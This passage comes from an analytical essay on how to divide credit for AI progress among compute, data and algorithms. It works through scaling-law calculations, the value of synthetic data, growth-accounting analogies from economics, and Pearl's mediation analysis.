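Ho and colleagues warned that a new method might help more at one scale than at another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. They measure an innovation's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain f(C), meaning that the new method with C/f(C) of compute performs as well as the old method with C. If f(C) is the same at every scale, the contributions of compute and algorithms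 multiply and their logarithms add, as the 58% calculation assumes.

For most innovations, f(C) was small and roughly constant. Together, all the changes the team tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the algorithms also interact with one another. Even with generous estimates for what the team did not test, the total stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

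By contrast, the gain from switching to transformers increased with scale. It was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extended to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the curves imply a 352-fold gain. The value of the Chinchilla finding also depends on scale. Earlier advice allocated too much of a growing budget to parameters and too little to text, a mistake that wasted more compute as budgets grew. Correcting it adds a factor of 3.7. With a factor of 2.6 for everything else, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

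These large figures are less certain than the small ones. The team's models had at most 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to the estimated slope for LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale. But the gain grew even within the experiments, and that is enough to undermine a simple division of credit. Suppose a new algorithm is worth ten times the compute at a small scale and a thousand times at a scale 10,000 times larger. A developer who adopts it and scales up by that amount gains seven factors of ten in all. The algorithm accounts for one of the seven (14%) if it came first, and three (43%) if compute came first. The Shapley value averages these, which gives the algorithm two (29%).

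The measured *rate* of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The algorithmic advantage of these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at twofold when they are compared with ordinary transformers. The growth comes entirely from rising compute, since the algorithm doesn't change during the series, yet a method like Ho and colleagues' could count it as algorithmic progress.

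Researchers still disagree about how much data quality contributes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better datasets account for no more than a threefold gain, though they call this highly uncertain, while Patel and Han give data the larger role. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, since perplexity depends on the test text and may miss what better data does for other tasks.

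### Questions with definite answers

Many questions about compute and data can be answered as firmly as the evidence allows, provided that whoever asks says what changes, from what starting point, and what stays fixed. For example, we can ask what ten times as many tokens would do for a model of a given size, or what they would do on a given budget, and the two questions have different answers. A Shapley share is also a definite number once somebody has listed the inputs, the outcome and the two models to compare, but calculating it doesn't show which list is right.

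Researchers can also decide between rival explanations, which Lewontin distinguishes from dividing up causes that work together. Whether a Qwen model improved after random rewards because it had memorised the test problems is a question of fact that new problems can help settle.

A developer would perhaps find it most useful to know how much of one input replaces a given amount of the other. Under the same law, the larger model in the worked example reached a loss of 2.131 with 200 billion tokens. Other combinations of the two inputs reach the same loss, if each token is used only once.

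| Tokens | Parameters needed | Compute, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 billion | 1 |
| 100 billion | 25 billion | 1.26 |
| 50 billion | 176 billion | 4.4 |
| 28 billion or fewer | None is enough | – |

A developer can reach the same loss with half the text by using only about a quarter more compute, but reaching it with a quarter of the text takes more than four times the compute. Below about 28 billion tokens, no model is large enough to reach that loss, and the only option is to get more data.

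## Whether convertibility makes the credit question ill-posed

If a developer can spend compute to get data, some of what we would count as data is compute in another form. Asking which of the two did more may then be like asking whether a dinner came from the groceries or from the money that bought them. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Developers can turn compute into training data.
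2. An input that one can buy with another input is not separate from it.
3. One can divide credit only among separate inputs.

It follows that the question of how much AI progress owes to compute, and how much to data, has no answer.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no author is known to have put it in this form. Hwang stated the premise about conversion in 2018, for simulation and self-play, but he used it to predict which jobs and companies would be affected. Lewontin's example of one man mixing mortar while another lays bricks suggests something like the premise about separate inputs. The premise about buying connects these two premises.

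### Which data compute can produce

AlphaZero fits the claim about conversion best, since compute produced every game it learned from. But it is also the case where credit is easiest to divide between compute and human data, because complete conversion removes human games as a candidate.

How much of a distilled model's gain to credit to compute depends on what its teacher trained on. In the Stanford experiments, the eight teachers had trained on the same human text as the student, so compute alone produced the gain. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from R1's solutions, it also gained indirectly from human text and problems that R1 had trained on and the Qwen model had not.

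R1-Zero's compute produced rollouts, which replaced worked solutions that people would have had to write. It did not produce the text used to train the base model or most of the problems, and more attempts at the same problems eventually stop helping.

For facts about recent events, the claim is false, because learning them takes new observations.

Developers can turn compute into some kinds of training data, at rates that vary enormously with the outside input, so the argument can't show that the credit question is meaningless for AI as a whole. Whether converting is worthwhile also depends on what collecting the data would cost. Hwang points out that copyright, privacy law and practical obstacles can make collection expensive or rule it out, in which case a developer may accept a very poor conversion rate.

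### What a generated token has to be worth

The scaling law used in the previous section can show what counts as a good rate for text. Suppose a developer has 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and only 20 billion human tokens. With a single pass over the text, the budget pays for a model with 100 billion parameters, and the predicted loss is

1.8172 + 0.0720 + 0.3557 = 2.245

Almost all of the avoidable loss now comes from the shortage of text. Suppose the developer instead spends part of the budget on generating 180 billion tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 30% of the budget. The remaining 70% pays for training a model with 7 billion parameters on all 200 billion tokens. If a generated token is as good as a human one, the loss is

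1.8172 + 0.1815 + 0.1532 = 2.152

Generated tokens are usually worth less than human ones. If each is worth a fraction w of a human token, the developer has the equivalent of 20 + 180w billion human tokens but still has to process all 200 billion. The two plans reach the same loss when w is about 0.19, or roughly a fifth. Generating only 80 billion tokens lowers this break-even value to about a sixth.

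| Plan | Parameters | Tokens processed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, one pass | 100 billion | 20 billion | 2.245 |
| With generated text worth as much as human text | 7 billion | 200 billion | 2.152 |
| With generated text worth a fifth as much | 7 billion | 200 billion | 2.243 |
| With generated text worth a fourteenth as much | 7 billion | 200 billion | 2.295 |
| Human text, four passes, each as good as new text | 25 billion | 80 billion | 2.148 |

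The value of a fourteenth comes from the best megadoc result, where 14 generated tokens saved one real token. At that rate, the developer would do better not to generate data. The comparison is loose, because those experiments used far less text and had already exhausted the gains from repetition. Still, the dataset here is 90% generated, while a share of about 30% worked best in Meta's experiments, so a value close to 1 is implausible.

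The last row shows that a single pass over the text is a poor baseline, because a developer short of text would normally train on it more than once. If we treat the first four passes as equally good, which is slightly generous, repetition reaches 2.148 without any generated text. That beats the generator's result even if we assume its tokens are as good as human ones. The two methods can be combined, but comparing the generator with a single pass gives it far too much credit.

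The calculation also leaves out the compute and data used to train the generator. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 200 billion human tokens and 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which equals the developer's whole budget. Its predicted loss is 2.131, so it is better than the model it helps to train. The developer might still want the smaller model because it takes less compute to run, or might be using a generator that another company trained. Either way, the plan depends on ten times as much human text as the developer owns.

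The developer could avoid this by training the generator on the same 20 billion tokens. That would take another 10% of the budget and raise the break-even value to about 0.23. That value would also be harder to reach, because the generator would itself be short of text, with a predicted loss of 2.333.

The plans in the table all have the same compute budget, and the developer owns the same human text in each. A better result from the generator would therefore show that the developer had used the compute better, with help from whatever human text the generator had learned from, not that compute mattered more than data.

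### Inputs that are themselves produced

The argument that compute and data are not separate is more plausible when it is based on production than on buying. If compute made the data, then listing both counts the same thing twice. An argument based on buying would apply too widely. Money buys both GPU-hours and the work of people who label images, so compute and human data would have stopped being separate as soon as both had a price.

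Economists have long had this problem with capital. In growth accounting, they divide a country's economic growth among labour, capital and a residual called total factor productivity, which covers better technology and anything else that raises output from the same inputs. But when technology improves, the economy produces more, and some of the extra output becomes new factories and machines. The standard method credits the resulting growth to capital, although better technology made the new capital possible.

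Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, calls the standard method misleading for this reason and summarises a correction from his 1975 paper. The standard method attributed 34% of US growth between 1948 and 1966 to productivity. When Hulten also credited productivity with the capital it had induced, its share rose to 64%.

In a later survey of the field, Hulten gives a simplified case in which capital earns a third of national income, and output per worker and capital per worker both grow at the same rate as technology. Standard accounting credits a third of the growth in output per worker to capital. But capital per worker grew only because technology improved, so capital's independent contribution is zero. In economies that don't fit this case, capital still gets credit for any investment that would have happened without the improvement in technology.

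Hulten accepts the standard figure as a correct measure of how much more an economy can produce from given inputs. The corrected figure measures how much growth that improvement led to. The choice between them matters when economists ask whether growth can last. Several studies found that Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan had grown mainly by accumulating capital and labour, which suggested that diminishing returns would eventually slow their growth. With a correction related to Hulten's, productivity's share of that growth rose from about a third to nearly half.

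The same choice arises for generated text. The small model in the previous section's example had 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens and a loss of 2.530. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter model above is 0.378 lower, assuming generated tokens are equivalent to human ones. If we count generated tokens as data, then by the law 54% of the reduction is due to tokens and 46% to parameters. If we credit them to the compute that produced them, compute gets all the credit, because the developer's human text is the same for both models.

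Data's share for the same two models is therefore either 54% or zero, depending on whether we measure what the model learned from or what the developer had to add. Someone trying to understand the model's abilities needs the 54% figure, while a planner worried about running out of text needs the zero.

The comparison with capital fails in two ways. First, growth accounting usually weights each input by its share of income, on the assumption that competitive markets pay for what an extra unit adds. Web pages and rollouts have no comparable market, so the weights have to come from a fitted law or an experiment. Second, generated text comes from both compute and the text that trained the generator, so crediting all of it to compute is the opposite of the mistake Hulten corrected. In the example, a full account would have to include the generator's 200 billion human tokens.

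### What compute does through data

Research on causation offers a way to separate the effect that compute has through generated data from the effect it has by itself. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the online edition of a 2001 paper, illustrates the method with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Pearl distinguishes three effects:

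- The total effect is what happens when patients take the drug and then as much aspirin as they like.
- The natural direct effect is what the drug would do if each patient took only the aspirin he or she would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is what would happen without the drug if each patient took the aspirin he or she would have taken with it.

In AI, compute takes the place of the drug and generated data takes the place of the aspirin. To find the direct effect, we give a developer a larger compute budget but only the data that the smaller budget would have produced. To find the indirect effect, we keep the budget small and supply the dataset that the larger budget would have produced. The second case is realistic, since one laboratory can publish generated data for another to download.

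In AlphaGo Zero, training compute had nearly all of its effect by generating games to train on, since learning from the finished games took so little compute. A developer with the whole compute budget but only 1% of the games could mostly just train on the same positions again.

The text example gives a very different result. The small developer has 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and generates no text. The large one has a hundred times as much compute and generates 180 billion tokens, again worth as much as human text. With the larger budget and no generated text, the loss falls from 2.530 to 2.245, a direct effect of 0.285. With the small budget and all the generated text, the loss hardly falls, because the developer doesn't have the compute to process many more tokens, so the indirect effect is about zero. The total effect is 0.378, which is 0.093 more than the direct and indirect effects combined.

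Pearl proves that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in linear models, but not in general. His general formula for the total subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change from the direct effect. Here, taking the generated text away from the large developer raises the loss by 0.093, which is an indirect effect of −0.093 on the reduction in loss. Subtracting that from the direct effect of 0.285 gives a total of 0.378.

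Epidemiologists have a name for the missing part. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) describes how to divide the total effect into four parts. The table applies this division to the text example, with definitions based on those in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*.

| Part | What produces it here | Reduction in loss |
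|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Extra compute with no generated text | 0.285 |
| Pure indirect effect | Generated text with no extra compute | about 0 |
| Reference interaction | Extra compute combined with text that the small developer would have generated anyway | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | Extra compute combined with text that exists because of it | 0.093 |

Mediated interaction is the part that depends on both conversion and interaction. According to Ikram and VanderWeele, statisticians often treat it as a nuisance, although it can provide important information. In this example it is the entire benefit of generating text, and would be zero if the tokens were worth only the break-even value.

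Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. As Pearl explains, researchers would have to observe the same patients both with and without treatment to know how much aspirin each would take. A developer can come much closer to measuring them by saving a generated dataset and training a second model on it with a different budget. This is practical for small models, but a developer is unlikely to repeat its largest training run just to find out where the gains came from.

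One input can therefore cause another and still have a separate effect that we can define and sometimes measure. We can't use the division to decide whether the 0.093 belongs to compute or to data. But that difficulty comes from the interaction between the two, and it would remain even if people had written all the text.

### Interaction without conversion

According to the premise about separate inputs, credit can be divided only when the inputs are separate. But separateness is not enough. In the earlier example with four models and in Google's experiment with 300 million images, nobody had converted compute into data, but the inputs still interacted, so there was no unique way to divide the gain.

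Economists also face this problem with ordinary inputs. Hulten calls it path dependence, meaning that a productivity index can give different results for the same start and end points, depending on the route the economy took between them. The index has a unique value only under strict conditions, one of which is that every plant in the economy has the same production function, apart from a constant multiplier.

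When economists compare two countries' productivity, the result may similarly depend on whose inputs they use. To calculate the Malmquist index, they estimate how much each country could produce with the other's technology and take the geometric mean of the two comparisons. Like the Shapley value, the index gives a definite number by averaging over a choice that the facts don't determine.

Inputs don't have to be separate for the credit question to be well-posed, either. Suppose one bricklayer hires another and pays him from his own wages. Although the first has bought the second's labour, we can still count the bricks each laid. We may also want to credit the first with having hired the second, as Hulten credits technology with the machines it made possible. Both ways of counting are clear because the total is the sum of the bricks each man laid.

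Credit can be divided into unique shares only if the effects of the inputs add, which is a different condition from the inputs being separate. In the Chinchilla scaling law, the effects of parameters and tokens on loss add, but those of compute and tokens don't, even when people wrote all the text.

The argument's conclusion is partly right, but its reason is wrong. There is usually no unique percentage of AI progress that belongs to compute, and this would be true even if nobody had ever trained a model on generated data. Conversion adds one more decision, which is whether to count generated data separately or as part of the inputs that produced it. That decision can change the answer a great deal, as the 54% and zero figures show, but the question has an answer once the person asking it states which way they are counting.

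A defender of the argument could still make the narrower claim that people who ask whether progress came from compute or data seldom say how they count generated examples, so their question has no definite answer as asked. This seems correct for recent models, whose developers rarely publish enough for an outsider to do the counting. But then the question is only incomplete, and more information would fix it.

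### Compute, experience and fossil fuel

Few of the best-known statements about compute and data are about percentages, and each holds up better when we read it as a claim about something else.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about research strategy. He argued that general methods that use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision. He counted learning from huge training sets among the methods that use computation, and described self-play as a way to apply a great deal of computation to a problem. On this reading, the essay does not address how much credit collected data deserves.

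AlphaGo Zero succeeded without human games or hand-designed features, which supports Sutton's view that built-in knowledge loses in the long run. Even if he is right, such knowledge can save compute at a given moment, as it did for KataGo.

By 2025, Sutton was arguing that AI needs a new kind of data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI systems to learn mainly from interacting with an environment, which they expect to produce far more data than the human data used today. They argue that any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data will "quickly become outstripped", so the data has to improve as the system does. The PaLM 2 experiments support this on a small scale, since the model learned more when its improved versions wrote the later solutions.

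Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which they say started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more. (The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes the 100 million as proof steps, which would be a much smaller achievement.) Even if we accept the thousand-to-one ratio, we can't use it to divide the credit, because it leaves out the roughly one million problems that people wrote and doesn't measure how much the system learned from each proof.

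Silver and Sutton do not think that computation alone can supply the experience. They distinguish rewards based on a person's advance judgement of an action from "grounded" rewards, which come from its consequences. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. They argue that a system trained only to imitate people would inherit their errors and, without contact with the world, become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing predictions against the world.

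This agrees with the data processing inequality for facts that could have been otherwise. It also limits how far Silver and Sutton's programme can run on compute. AlphaProof's environment was Lean, which can check proofs as fast as the hardware allows, but observing a user's sleep over six months takes six months, however many chips the developer owns. Silver and Sutton mention simulators and learned models of the world as partial substitutes, but they say that earlier systems trained in simulation failed to carry over to open-ended real problems. Their "experience" is best described as collected data for some tasks and compute converted into data for others.

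They also acknowledge that experience and human data can overlap. People are part of the environment, so a user's report that a cake tasted good is both human data and a consequence of the system's recipe. They propose using a small amount of such feedback to steer a large amount of learning from other signals. Counting examples would make the human share look tiny, even though the feedback determined what the system was trying to do.

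Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, emphasized data in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, calling it the fossil fuel of AI. He said that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet, so pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He named synthetic data as one of the things that might follow.

As a claim about supply, this fits estimates of how much human text exists, though the date when it runs out is uncertain. But training doesn't use up text the way burning uses up fuel. Thousands of developers can train on the same page, and each can do so several times. The comparison does capture an important feature of conversion, since people can use fossil fuel to build wind turbines, just as developers use human text to train the models that generate more text. The old supply still contributes to the new one, so a low share of human text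 in a training set can be misleading.

Another view is that tasks and checkers are the new data, since reinforcement learning has plenty of attempts but not many good problems or reliable ways to mark them. The gains Zeng and colleagues got from their 400 hand-built environments are good evidence for this. This view identifies what is scarce better than a count of tokens does. It also revives the old dispute, with tasks in place of data, because progress now depends on both compute and tasks, and more of either helps little without the other.

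### Credit for the 2012 revival

Developers can now generate labelled pictures with a computer, but in 2012 AlexNet learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled. Hwang puts the full ImageNet collection at 14 million images in 20,000 categories.

AlexNet's creators already turned a very little compute into training data by cropping and mirroring the photographs to make many slightly different versions of each. They reported that the network overfitted badly without these versions. The technique greatly increased the number of training examples, much as AlphaGo Zero later turned each position into eight. But every version came from a photograph with a human label, so the technique extended the collected data without replacing it.

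Convertibility could still matter to a historian who asks whether ImageNet was indispensable, but only if the conversion was possible with the technology of 2012. If researchers could have generated a good enough substitute then, the revival might have happened without ImageNet. They almost certainly could not have, because they had computer graphics but nothing like today's image generators, which themselves learned from enormous collections of photographs.

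Go shows more clearly that data can contribute without being indispensable, because a substitute for human games came so soon. AlphaGo had learned from human games when it beat Lee Sedol, and only a year later AlphaGo Zero reached that level without them.
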